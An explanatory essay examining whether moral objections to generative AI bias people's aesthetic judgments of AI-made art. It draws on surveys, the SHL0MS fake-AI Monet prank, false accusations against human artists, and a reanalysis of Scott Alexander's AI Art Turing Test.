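# Do ethical objections to generative AI colour judgments of its art? Evidence from blind tests and labelling experiments

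## What counts as judging AI art on its merits, and how to test for bias

Generative art is pictures, text or music that an AI model produces from a prompt, usually a short description of what the user wants. Image generators such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E came into wide use in 2022. Their developers trained them on very large collections of captioned pictures, many copied from the web without their creators' consent. Some critics raise ethical objections to how companies make or use generative AI. Others say the output is poor, because the pictures look wrong or the prose is flat.

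People often object to AI art on both ethical and aesthetic grounds. An illustrator might look at a generated landscape and say that the model "was trained on stolen work", and also that the landscape is bad. Her first remark is about how the model was made, and her second is about the colours and shapes in the picture. If she would still think the landscape bad knowing nothing about the training, she has two separate complaints. If not, her view of the picture rests at least partly on something outside it, and it matters what that is.

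People can object to generative AI on ethical grounds without complaining about the quality of its output, and vice versa. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professionals for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. One illustrator tried Midjourney during its testing phase and gave it up after learning that the developers had used art without permission. Another dropped similar tools because they "consistently failed to produce useable results", and a comic artist wrote that generated images "look like crap". Survey answers like these can't show how one complaint affects the other in someone who holds both, so researchers need experiments to test that.

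### The ethical objections and who holds them

Artists most often object to generative AI by calling it "theft". Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, argues that what is stolen is artists' labour. The theft is not a heist, since nobody has lost an original. Plagiarism fits some cases, because a model occasionally reproduces a training picture almost exactly and users can ask for a living artist's style by name, but those cases do not condemn every use of a generator. Goetze bases the labour argument on John Locke's account of property. People own themselves and therefore their labour, so when they mix that labour with materials they have a right to use, they own the result. An artist who makes a picture from the common stock of ideas and techniques therefore owns the picture. A developer who takes it to build a model is like a baker who makes a cake from grain stolen from a farmer. The baker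 did real work but had no right to the grain.

Goetze gives two replies to the objection that artists learn from one another's pictures too, so either nearly all art is theft or none is. The first is that artists share work on the understanding that other people will learn from it. That understanding does not cover mass copying by software companies, so the companies needed explicit consent. The second is that one painter who imitates another does little harm, while a generator that draws on billions of images can take away the income of a whole trade. A developer who licensed every training picture would meet the demand for consent, but the lost income would remain, and Goetze accepts that royalties would not cure it. Neither reply depends on how the pictures look, and Goetze allows that the results of image generators can be impressive.

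In February 2025, the auction house Christie's offered 34 works made with AI. *Cancel the Christie's AI Art Auction* (2025), an open letter with 6,566 signatures, accused AI companies of "mass theft of human artists' work" and of selling products that compete with the artists they copied. It did not discuss the quality of the works. Christie's director of digital art, Nicole Sales Giles, replied "That's influence. Not theft", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Christie's AI art auction inspires protests* (2025). The sale took $728,784, according to Christie's own page, *Augmented Intelligence* (2025).

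The open letter's objection to training on copyrighted work without permission did not apply to every piece in the Christie's auction. Ed Newton-Rex, who signed the letter and runs a nonprofit that presses for fairer sourcing of training data, thought it likely that "at least nine or so" of the works came from models trained this way, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction*. Refik Anadol had trained the model behind one of the others on public NASA images, and the oldest piece came from a drawing program that Harold Cohen began in the 1960s. A visitor could not have told which works the objection applied to by looking at them.

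The second large objection is lost work. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, in which 58% of about 600 respondents said they had lost work to generative AI. Only a fifth of the members replied, and those who did also reported a 10% rise in income over the year. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that the Association of Illustrators and four other groups found cancelled commissions and scraped portfolios in evidence from more than 10,000 British creators.

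Another complaint is that generators flood the market with poor material. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, the neuroaesthetics researcher Ionela Bara notes that many novelists believe AI is swamping readers with low-quality prose. Unlike the other objections, this one includes a judgment of quality. A person who makes it may disapprove of generative AI because they think its output is bad, rather than the other way round.

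The share of artists who object to generative AI depends heavily on whom researchers ask. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 self-described artists in 2023 for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*. About 62% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 45% saw them as a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both. About 80% wanted developers to disclose their training data. In the later survey by Jiang and colleagues, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly. The difference may reflect how the artists were recruited rather than a change in opinion. Lovato's team drew about half its respondents from a commercial survey panel. Jiang's team recruited mostly through artists' social media and advertised a study of effects on the workplace, which the researchers concede may have attracted people with stronger grievances.

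### Three verdicts that run together

"This AI picture is bad" can mean that it looks bad, that making it was no achievement, or that nobody should have made it.

Perceptible merit is the quality anyone can see, hear or read in a work. Muddy colour or a hand with six fingers lowers a picture's perceptible merit, whoever or whatever made it. Achievement is what the maker accomplished in producing the work, so it depends on how the work was made. Two identical landscapes could differ greatly in achievement if a painter spent four months on one and someone generated the other in a few seconds from a one-sentence prompt. Whether someone should have made the picture is a moral question about consent, pay and consequences.

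The best-known early quarrel over generative art was about achievement. In August 2022 Jason Allen won a fine arts competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he had produced largely with Midjourney. People argued over whether he had cheated, not over the look of the picture, which had just won first prize. Goetze compares the case to a runner taking a bus to the finish line of a marathon.

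In ordinary talk, people often mix ethical objections with judgments of the art itself. The queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) called the training of image models "stealing" and also described work as having or lacking a "soul". They might see the missing soul in the image, perhaps as a deadness in the faces, or they might be responding to the knowledge that no person made it. Philosophers disagree about whether a work's origin is part of its merit, so a lower rating for an AI picture need not be an error. A rater asked "how good is this as a work of art?" may reasonably take off marks for a lack of achievement. That deduction is much harder to defend when the question is "how harmonious are the colours?"

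### Why a verdict might be harsh

Suppose the illustrator gives the generated landscape 2 out of 7. She may be right, since people who look at pictures for a living may notice faults of perspective or anatomy that others miss. Or she may be marking it down because she thinks it lacks effort, skill or a mind behind it, in which case she is grading achievement and would say so if asked.

Her disapproval may also have changed how the work looked to her. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good or bad judgment of one trait spreads to unrelated traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another group watched the films without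 sound and rated his looks about the same in both, so his appearance did not explain the difference. The students' liking for him altered their judgment of his looks even though they had enough information to judge his looks independently.

What they believed about their own reasoning is just as relevant. Most denied that their liking had affected the ratings. Those who had seen the cold teacher reported the opposite influence: his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. An illustrator who insists that she dislikes AI because its pictures are ugly could be perfectly sincere and have the order backwards. (She could also be correct. Asking her will not settle it.)

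Motivated reasoning goes beyond a spreading dislike, because it involves weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to get the answer right, from directional goals, the wish to arrive at a particular answer. People with a directional goal still look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give way when they find none. But they search selectively without noticing, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". In one experiment that Kunda reviews, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime, and each group found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted its view.

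Criticism of a work's quality can therefore be accurate in every detail and still be motivated, meaning that it comes from a wish to reach a negative verdict rather than from the features it cites. The illustrator enlarges the landscape, searches the background and finds a real fault, a fence post that turns into a tree. Her search is still biased if she would never have enlarged a colleague's painting or would have forgiven the same fault in it. Goetze, who sides with the protesters, concedes that economic fear might motivate some arguments that AI images are not art, and points out that nineteenth-century critics dismissed photography in nearly the same terms.

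People also sometimes deliberately criticise a picture they think is decent, because praising it would be disloyal or risky. One respondent told Jiang and colleagues that illustrators are blacklisted immediately if art directors catch them using AI, and called this "a death sentence". Public comments made under that sort of pressure are poor evidence of what people think of the pictures.

Enthusiasts also face pressures that could affect their judgment. An artist or auction house with money in the sale wants the works to be good, and a manager who has bought the software wants it to work. One employee in the same survey described a boss who kept pushing AI after every department using it had reported that it did some things worse. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that calling a system "AI" evaluates it as well as describing it, and can make it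 seem prestigious and sophisticated. The label could therefore impress some viewers even if it puts others off.

People can object to generative AI on moral grounds and still think well of the tools. In Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), 92% of a middle group of undecided creative workers opposed training on artists' work without consent, and 86% said AI had been positive for their own work. Many in this group evidently held both views, though Adobe sells AI tools, and saying AI has been positive for one's work is different from saying it makes good pictures.

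### What each kind of experiment can separate

A blind test, in which judges are not told whether a picture is AI-generated, is the most direct check for real flaws. If generated pictures still score lower, label-driven dislike cannot easily explain it. It is also hard for judges to use their ratings to show loyalty to one side when they have not been told which pictures are AI-generated. However, removing the labels does not guarantee that judges will not guess. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it. Careful researchers therefore ask judges to guess each picture's origin as well as rate it.

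Experiments that correctly label pictures as human-made or AI-made resemble life outside the laboratory, but they make it hard to tell whether a gap in ratings comes from the pictures or the labels.

Researchers can solve that problem with false labels. They show viewers the same picture, telling a random half that a person made it and the other half that an AI did. Because the picture is the same, its flaws cannot explain a difference between the two groups' ratings. That difference is called the label effect. But the label "made by AI" changes many beliefs at once, including beliefs about effort, intention, theft and how good such pictures usually are. The design shows that the label matters, but not which of those beliefs caused the effect.

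Experimenters can test the effect of the moral belief by telling everyone that the picture is AI-made and giving only some of them information about training. Bara used this approach in the research she describes in Scientific American, where half the viewers read a short account of how the model learns from a dataset of art. Those viewers learned both how mechanical the process is and whose pictures went into it, so either could affect their judgments. A more precise test would describe the same process to both groups and change only whether the artists had agreed and been paid.

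Finally, researchers can compare people by their attitude to AI, a possible moderator (a characteristic of people or settings that makes an effect larger or smaller). If moral disapproval drives the label effect, people who disapprove should show more of it. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random. People who object may also have seen more bad AI pictures, and so expect the next one to be bad without wanting it to be. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) discuss this problem as observational equivalence in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. People's wishes and existing beliefs usually coincide, and either can produce the same skewed judgment. They add that the skew may be reasonable, since someone whose expectations are well grounded in experience has reason to look harder at a case that seems to contradict them. Other theorists hold that people should treat evidence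 the same way whether or not they welcome it.

Experiments can separate the effect of people's wishes from the effect of their prior beliefs. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine doubted it more than women who consumed little, while men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine. The doubt appeared only when the article described the risk as serious. An equivalent test for art would compare illustrators whose livelihood is at stake with people who have seen just as much AI output but stand to lose nothing. Hutmacher and colleagues also cite a study that measured beliefs and wishes separately, hid the results of the research from some of the judges, and found that both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias.

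### The bias index

A simple subtraction puts a number on the label effect:

bias index = mean rating under the human label − mean rating under the AI label

A positive value means the same work does better when people think a human made it, and a negative value means it does better when they think AI made it. The index's name is a convenience, since a positive value does not always mean people judged wrongly, as the case of achievement shows.

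The following ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented. Different viewers see each version.

| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture a person painted | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Picture a model generated | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The index is 1.0 for both pictures. A researcher who used only true labels would compare 5.4 with 3.8 and find a gap of 1.6. Of that, 0.6 is a difference between the pictures that viewers also notice without labels, and 1.0 comes from the labels. The critics in this example are therefore exaggerating a real difference. The index combines two effects that the middle column lets us separate. The AI label lowers a picture's score by 0.6 and the human label raises it by 0.4, so part of what looks like hostility to machines is favouritism towards people.

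None of this shows a moral cause. Suppose that half the viewers of the generated picture object to how companies train the models and half have no moral complaint. Both halves give it 4.8 under the human label. Under the AI label, the objectors give it 3.3 and the rest 4.3, which average to the 3.8 in the table. The index is 1.5 among objectors and 0.5 among the others. Moral disapproval cannot explain that 0.5, because those viewers do not disapprove. The extra 1.0 among objectors might come from moral disapproval or from a firmer belief that typing a prompt takes no skill. If the index had been 1.0 in both halves, the table would have looked the same, but disapproval would have explained none of the difference between the labels.

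Averages can also hide the label's effect. If half the viewers were critics with an index of 1.0 and half were enthusiasts with an index of −1.0, the overall index would be zero, even though the label had moved each group's ratings by a full point.

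## A real Monet posted online as AI-generated

On 12 May 2026 an anonymous conceptual artist who goes by SHL0MS posted a picture of a real Monet painting on X. SHL0MS claimed to have just generated the image with AI in the style of Monet, added X's "Made with AI" label, and asked people to explain thoroughly "what makes this inferior to a real Monet painting". *Devious Prankster Posts Real Monet Painting, Tells People It's AI-Generated* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identified it as a cropped image of one of Monet's *Water Lilies*, painted about 1915 and owned by the Neue Pinakothek in Munich.

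The post was like a false-label experiment without a comparison group, because everybody saw the picture labelled as AI-generated.

The post had 7 million views, according to John (2026), in *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people*. Most viewers wrote nothing, so Lichtenberg (2026), in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, was wrong to present a similar figure as the number of critics. Semafor reported "hundreds" of replies, King (2026), in *Age of opportunism or radical futurism?*, "more than 600", and John thousands. Six hundred replies would be about one for every 12,000 views, and 5,000 would be one for every 1,400.

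### The faults people found

PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* collected many of the replies. Some said the composition was incoherent and had no clear focal point, and one critic drew red lines over the picture to show how badly it led the eye. Others disliked the colours, especially the purple around the lily pads. Commenters also said that the surface lacked the ridges and creases of real paint and that the reflections were "just noise splattered". One person felt nothing and compared the picture to wallpaper, and another wrote 850 words on its shortcomings.

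Some of these complaints contradict each other. One critic found the colours dull and another found them too distinct and contrasty. One called the background "egregiously vague", while another thought the picture had too much detail. The critics can't all have been reporting defects that anyone would see, but people disagree about good paintings too, so the contradictions don't prove that anybody invented a fault.

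One person replied that the AI could not tell reflections from submerged plants and was "combining tokens from the two randomly" (tokens are the small units in which many AI models process data). No AI had made the picture, so this explanation was factually wrong, whatever one thinks of the painting.

A few people recognised the painting, or came close. The art historian A.V. Marraccini, whom Harrison Dupré quotes, identified it as a detail from a late Monet because the brushstrokes resembled those of his *Agapanthus* in New York and the late pictures have the same wild impasto (thickly applied paint). Marraccini also took the purple, which one critic had counted against the picture, as evidence that Monet painted it. His late pictures contain more lilac and purple because his perception of colour had changed. The oil painter Kendric Tonn disagreed that the painting lacked depth, pointing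 to the flat plane of the lily pads and the inverted space of the reflected willow. He called it "not a top-tier Monet" but a very credible one.

Other critics described the picture accurately but drew the wrong conclusion. One complained that the further back you look, "the less it looks like anything at all". That is a fair description of late Monet, whose work had become "almost pure abstraction" by the 1920s, according to The Met's *Exploring Late Monet with Art Historian Kathryn Calley Galitz*. The critic wrongly expected a real Monet to look more like a real place.

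SHL0MS revealed the truth within hours, and people began deleting their replies, though other users had already saved screenshots. A few closed their accounts, and SHL0MS received death threats. Fakewhale's *The Fake AI Image That Was Actually Monet* (2026) reports that some people kept insisting the picture looked AI-generated. Others now said it was a poor example of the *Water Lilies*. SHL0MS finds that second reaction "suggestive", presumably of people saving face. They may have been, but Tonn had also placed the picture below Monet's best while arguing that it looked genuine. Without ratings from before the post, we can't tell whether people were making excuses or giving their real opinion of the painting.

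Two days later SHL0MS turned the image into an NFT (a tradable digital token) titled *Inferior Image*. Jediwolf, one of the users who had saved the screenshots, bought it for about $42,900.

### The post as an experiment

SHL0MS told Meier (2026), in *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art*, that the aim was to expose a "latent bias". The artist argued that five critics would have proved nothing, but there had been thousands. The large number doesn't strengthen the evidence much, because people chose whether to reply, and someone who thought the picture lovely had little reason to answer a request for its faults. The designer Paul Macgregor, also quoted by Harrison Dupré, thought the episode revealed more about Twitter than about AI and art.

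SHL0MS then did a second round of selecting. Many of the first replies were personal insults, general remarks about AI, or arguments that a generated image is not a painting and so can't be compared with one. The artist prepared standard responses to the five or ten most common objections and used them to steer people towards criticising the image in detail, on the premise that AI had made it. SHL0MS then reposted the replies that offered such criticism, so that people who found the work later could see them in one place, and told Meier, "I was curating the results people wanted to see".

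On the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that opponents of AI art openly object on ethical as well as aesthetic grounds. Another replied that the post had still caught them attacking "the artifacts themselves" instead of making the deeper argument. But SHL0MS had asked them to criticise the artifact and had pushed back when they talked about anything else, so the replies don't show which complaint they would have made without that steering.

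The question also presented the picture as inferior, so anyone who took it at face value had to look for the reason. A third commenter compared this to serving people chicken and telling them it is a plate of bugs, which would naturally make some of them recoil. Someone replied that the critics had done more than recoil, since they had confidently listed specific, made-up reasons. Both points seem right, because the question explains why so many people found fault but doesn't excuse their confidence.

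The critics had a partial excuse. SHL0MS had cropped the image, so people who attacked the composition were judging a crop that Monet did not choose. They were also looking at a screen. MoMA's *Agapanthus*, the picture Marraccini had in mind, is nearly two metres high, and the texture of thick paint on a canvas that size barely shows on a phone. The person who saw "granulated pixelation" instead of texture may have been describing the file correctly. Still, Marraccini and Tonn were looking at the same file, and both found the paint convincing.

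Nobody asked the people who replied what they thought of AI companies. One wrote "AI needs to go", but someone with no moral objection to AI could have made most of the listed criticisms by believing the label, expecting a machine's imitation to be weak, and looking for weaknesses. One person said the picture felt like an undergraduate's study from a museum visit, which suggests that thinking it was a copy might have been enough to prompt the criticism. Another said there was "no talent to it", a complaint about achievement that would have been reasonable if the label had been true.

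The post shows that some people, when asked, will confidently list specific faults in a painting by one of the most admired artists in history. It does not show how many people would do this, or why. We normally take detail as a sign that a critic has looked carefully, but some of the Monet critics gave precise descriptions of errors that were not there. The illustrator who finds a fence post turning into a tree has found a real flaw, whatever made her look for it. But because people can also describe imaginary flaws in detail, a long list of flaws in an AI picture is weak evidence that they caused the dislike, and somebody has to check them against the picture.

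### How to run it properly

A controlled version would use several little-known Monets and several AI imitations of his work, all uncropped and at the same resolution. Researchers would recruit people without mentioning AI and exclude anyone who recognised a painting. They would then tell each viewer, at random, that the picture was by Monet, by an AI model or by an art student copying Monet, or tell them nothing. The student label would help separate a low opinion of AI from a low opinion of copies. If viewers rated pictures with the student label as low as those with the AI label, there would be no sign that they objected to AI in particular.

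Every participant would rate the picture and then write about it. Half would be asked neutrally for its strengths and weaknesses, and half would be asked what makes it inferior to Monet's best work. If the second group found many faults even when the picture was labelled as a Monet, the wording of the question would explain much of the criticism on X. Specialists who had not seen the labels would then check whether each fault was visible in the picture.

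To test whether ethical objections influence ratings, researchers would need to survey participants some weeks before showing them the painting. The survey would seem unrelated and would ask whether AI companies wrong the artists whose work they use, and how good participants expect AI pictures to be. Researchers would then compare people who expect the same quality but differ in their moral views. If the gap between ratings under Monet's name and under the AI label were larger among the objectors, disapproval would be a plausible cause. If the gap were the same in both groups, the harsh replies to SHL0MS would probably be due more to low expectations. Researchers have already run parts of this design with pictures, and in experiments with poems and prose, readers praised or faulted the same features depending on the label.

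### Human artists accused of using AI

The critics' mistake cost Monet nothing. A living artist can lose work and reputation when people wrongly decide that a picture is AI-generated.

In December 2022 Ben Moran, a digital illustrator in Vietnam, posted *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. The fantasy picture was a commissioned book cover that had taken about a month. Artnet News (2023) reported that the moderators removed it under their rule against AI art and banned Moran. Moran offered to send the layered Photoshop files as proof. A moderator replied that even if Moran had painted it, "it's so obviously an A.I.-prompted design that it doesn't matter". The moderator advised Moran to find a different style, saying that nobody would believe the denial and that AI could do better in seconds. The moderators then blocked Moran from messaging them for 30 days.

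The moderator's answer meant that it didn't matter how the picture had actually been made. Moran's style resembled what generators often produce, possibly because developers had trained them on pictures of that kind, and the resemblance was enough for a ban. Moran did not oppose the rule, and had written nine days before posting the picture that visual art should come from "the strokes of a pen" and not from typed commands.

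A moderator later told Vice that trolls had swarmed the forum after Moran went public, and that reversing the ban would let the trolls dictate to the community.

In one Chinese market for commissioned anime-style art, such disputes are now tried in public, under set rules, through an "AI duidu", or drawing bet. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who had taken part in one. The accused artist draws a new picture on a livestream, usually on a subject the accuser sets, and experienced artists and buyers vote on whether the disputed picture involved AI. Both sides often stake money, commonly two or three times the artist's usual fee.

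Accusers win most of these bets. One interviewee guessed that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves. Another thought this was because people rarely challenge artists whose work shows no visible problems. Nobody has an independent record of how the disputed pictures were made, so we can't tell from the interviews how many verdicts were wrong. But the procedure does seem biased towards finding artists guilty. People treat withdrawing as a partial confession, and they have taken videos offered as proof of innocence as further evidence against the artist. Some artists avoid correcting a line on the stream in case it looks suspicious. Artists who lose can be blacklisted and have commissions cancelled, and Shen and colleagues found few ways for a wrongly accused artist to recover. One accused artist reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

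Luccioni and LaCroix report that accusations of using AI have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on newcomers who have not yet developed a recognisable style. Established names get accused too. Every video on Jordan's YouTube channel in the last couple of years has drawn comments shaming it for AI artwork, the musician complains in the blog post *Not Everything is AI Art*. But fame makes an accusation easier to answer. When viewers decided in October 2026 that a short cartoon in an Olivia Rodrigo music video was AI-generated, her official fan account posted footage of the hand-drawn characters in production, according to Creative Bloq's *Olivia Rodrigo just showed creatives how to deal with false design allegations*.

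Artists without a production team have to collect their own evidence that they made their work. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* said that friends who draw fan art now record time-lapse videos of themselves at work in case somebody accuses them of using AI. Some were also trying to draw in a more distinctive style, which is roughly what the r/Art moderator had told Moran to do.

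## Choosing favourites without labels in the AI Art Turing Test

The people who attacked the Monet had seen a false label. In October 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, showed his readers 50 pictures without labels. He asked them whether a person or an AI model had made each one, and then which one they liked best. About 11,000 people took part. Alexander called it the AI Art Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's.

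Humans made 24 of the 50 pictures, and AI generated the other 26. The human works ranged from an Italian saint of about 1435 to a Basquiat skull and recent digital illustrations. Two AI hobbyists, Jack Galler and Ryan Wise, supplied 17 of the AI pictures. Alexander tried to pick the best of both kinds. He rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and he avoided DALL-E's "house style" because everyone already recognised it. He also avoided human works that would have been too easy to spot, such as pop art or wrestlers with tangled limbs. Participants were asked not to zoom in.

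According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the median score was 60%, or 30 pictures out of 50, when guessing would get about 25. Many people went by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If each style had been split evenly between human and AI pictures, they would have called 75% of the pictures in nineteenth-century styles human, but only 31% of the digital art. Most people took each AI-generated Impressionist picture for human, but not the only human one, a village scene by Gauguin. 60% thought Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* was AI-generated, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like gibberish to English readers.

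### What people who loathed AI art chose

After showing the pictures, Alexander asked people to rate AI art from 1 to 5, and 1,278 gave it a 1. These people, he wrote, "still preferred AI paintings to humans when they didn't know which were which". His evidence was that the two pictures they most often named as favourites were AI-generated, as were five of their top ten. Toohey (2024) used the claim as a headline, *AI art haters unknowingly prefer AI-generated works, according to test*, and Futurism's *Egg on Face* repeated it.

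Alexander also published everyone's answers, and in October 2026 Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng reanalysed them for *Beauty Is Human*. Their analysis included 1,106 people who had given AI art a 1, the lowest rating, and had both named a favourite picture and guessed its origin. Of these, 47% had chosen an AI-generated picture. Because 52% of the pictures were AI-generated, this was a slight preference for human art. Among those with the highest opinion of AI art, 60% chose an AI-generated favourite.

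Alexander's ranking and the 47% are both correct, because the ranking shows only the most popular pictures. Across all the respondents in the reanalysis, the two most popular pictures, a riverside café and a leafy lane, took 13% of the votes. The other 87% were spread over 48 pictures. Suppose 100 people each vote for one of ten pictures, five by AI and five by humans. If two of the AI pictures get 20 and 18 votes and the other three get 3 each, AI takes the top two places but gets only 47 votes in total. The human pictures get the other 53, with 10 or 11 each.

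The choice of pictures also helped the AI works reach the top of the ranking. Most of the best-liked AI pictures were Impressionist in style, and the only human Impressionist work in the test was the unpopular Gauguin. When Alexander removed all the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places and the number of AI pictures in the top ten across all participants fell from six to four.

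So the headline was wrong about what these people preferred, but the result still counts against the claim that AI art is always ugly. Nearly half of the people with the lowest opinion of it liked an AI-generated picture better than anything by Basquiat, Klee or Hockney. Alexander suggested that they might be tired of seeing so many bad AI pictures in the same house style, which he had deliberately kept out of the test. In the same way, someone who dislikes musicals may still love one of the 26 that an enthusiast recommends.

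Alexander asked for people's opinion of AI art "on an artistic level", leaving aside social questions such as whether it plagiarises human artists. Someone who thought the training was theft but the pictures were lovely should have answered 5. Many ethical objectors probably answered 1, but that answer doesn't show that a person objected ethically. Alexander didn't ask about ethics, so we can't compare objectors' favourites with anyone else's. People also gave their opinion after looking at the pictures, which may have changed it.

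### Favourites that people thought were human

The respondents were guessing each picture's origin throughout the test, so they could still judge a picture less favourably because of where they thought it came from. The next table gives the reanalysis figures for each level of opinion, where 1 is the most negative.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-generated favourite | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
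| Thought it human, among those who chose one | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| Chose an AI-generated favourite and thought it human | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it. Among the most negative respondents, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite and 80% of those thought a person had made it, which gives about 37% of the whole group (the unrounded figures are slightly lower than those printed). Among the most positive, the figures were 60% and 56%, which gives about 34%. People at both ends of the scale were therefore about equally likely to choose an AI picture as their favourite and believe a person had made it.

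The groups differed far more over pictures they believed to be AI-generated. About 9% of the most negative group chose as their favourite an AI picture that they had correctly identified as one, compared with about 26% of the most positive group. This is roughly what we would expect if the critics passed over good pictures because they suspected AI had made them, or if they saw faults that both revealed the pictures as AI-generated and made them less appealing.

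The critics were a little better at spotting AI pictures, with 63.9% of their answers correct against 60.3% for the most positive group. That difference is less than two pictures in fifty, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But people who notice the same fault can mind it to different degrees, and the survey didn't measure how much they minded.

The groups also chose different AI pictures. Other respondents thought the most negative group's AI favourites were human-made 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the most positive group's. The most negative group apparently preferred AI pictures that looked less like AI art. Even when Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared people who had chosen the same AI picture, the most negative were about 9 percentage points more likely to think a person had made it.

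### Liking a picture and thinking a person made it

In every group, people tended to credit their favourite picture to a human artist. Overall, they called it human-made 77% of the time, compared with 55% among people who hadn't chosen those pictures. After the researchers adjusted for how readily each person answered "human" and how human each picture generally looked, people were still 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. The link was positive for all 50 pictures. For the riverside café, 88% of people who chose it as their favourite thought a person had painted it, compared with 67% of everyone else.

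This could be a label effect that people produce for themselves, by guessing who made a picture and enjoying it less if they think a machine did. If so, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and it was, at 25 points among the most negative and 17 among the most positive. People also named their favourite at the end, so they could have ruled out the pictures they had already marked as AI.

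The influence could run the other way, with people treating their own pleasure as evidence. If a picture moves them, they conclude that somebody with feelings must have made it. One respondent explained a "human" verdict by writing "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". This would explain why even enthusiasts show a link of 17 points, although an enthusiast may still care about human authorship. Few people gave such reasons outright: only 1.7% of the written explanations mentioned beauty, emotion, creativity or anything similar, and 14% mentioned technical clues such as hands or inconsistencies. (One person judged a picture human because it "looks too boring for an AI".)

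If people enjoy a picture less because they believe AI made it, suspicion alone can spoil a good picture, which would be bias. But if they believe AI made it because they don't enjoy it, the 22 points are mistakes about authorship and don't show that anyone's taste was unfair. That would still be a problem for human artists, because people would suspect AI whenever they didn't enjoy an artist's work.

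A third possibility is that something in the picture, such as a sense of purpose, makes a viewer both like it and think of a human maker. Fame doesn't explain the link, which was just as large among the 4,704 people who had never seen any of the pictures before, and nearly the same for AI-generated favourites as for human ones. People may also just want their own answers to be consistent. The researchers couldn't rule that out, though they found the same link in an experiment where readers rated poems before guessing who wrote them.

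They suggest a way to separate the first two explanations. People in a good mood report being more satisfied with their lives, but the effect fades if someone points out what caused the mood. An experimenter could put viewers in a good mood with something unrelated to the pictures, then remind half of them what caused it. The reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it if people use pleasure as evidence of a human maker, but it should make little difference if beliefs about origin drive the pleasure.

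### Faults that artists noticed

A friend of Alexander's who makes digital art under the name Ilzo did very well on an early version of the test. She especially disliked *Ancient Gate*, a picture of a ruined gateway that Alexander liked, because it was "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent". She said the discs on the left, centre and right should match but differ in size and colour. The left column has a sort of door with a massive top, but the right column, where one would expect another door, has two and a half arches that trail off. The flaking paint suggests wear, but it isn't clear what the gate would have looked like when new. She said human artists get vague when they don't know what the details should be, so viewers aren't tempted to look closer and be disappointed.

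Anyone can check these claims by looking at the gate, which isn't true of several of the Monet complaints. Ilzo told Alexander that a lot of artists' anger over AI was economic anxiety, which she didn't share because art was her hobby. She compared AI pictures to a cheap, over-sweetened protein shake that friends keep serving at dinner parties and calling the future of food.

Most people could tell that the gateway was AI-generated, and only 9% thought a human had made it. Yet 327 people named it their favourite, making it the tenth most popular picture in the test, and 78% of them had correctly said that it was AI. The faults Ilzo listed are real, but evidently neither they nor the picture's origin spoiled it for these viewers.

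The scores give some support to the idea that critics of AI art see more in pictures than other people do. The average score was about 60%, while people who hated AI art scored 64%, professional artists 66%, and people who were both 68%. Alexander concluded that "maybe some people hate AI because they have an artist's eye" for small faults. But a score of 68% still means 16 mistakes in 50 pictures. People can also recognise AI pictures without finding them worse. In the reanalysis, people who regularly generate or critique AI images scored 65%, slightly higher than those who loathed them, presumably because they know what generators tend to produce.

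A larger study, *Organic or Diffused* (2024), found a much bigger advantage for artists. Each participant classified 20 images drawn from a pool of 670, in styles from anime to oil painting. Excluding "not sure" answers, 177 members of the public got 59% right, 3,803 professional artists 75%, and 13 well-known experts 83%. The professionals often pointed to hands, hair and eyes, or to armour that should have been symmetrical but wasn't.

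The researchers then showed the experts the six AI pictures that had fooled the most professionals and asked what was wrong with them. In a sketch, some lines looked like a mixture of pencil and charcoal and others like neither. In a portrait, the reflections in the two eyes didn't match and the ends of the hair flowed against the rest. One watercolour had white painted over dark, which isn't possible with transparent paint.

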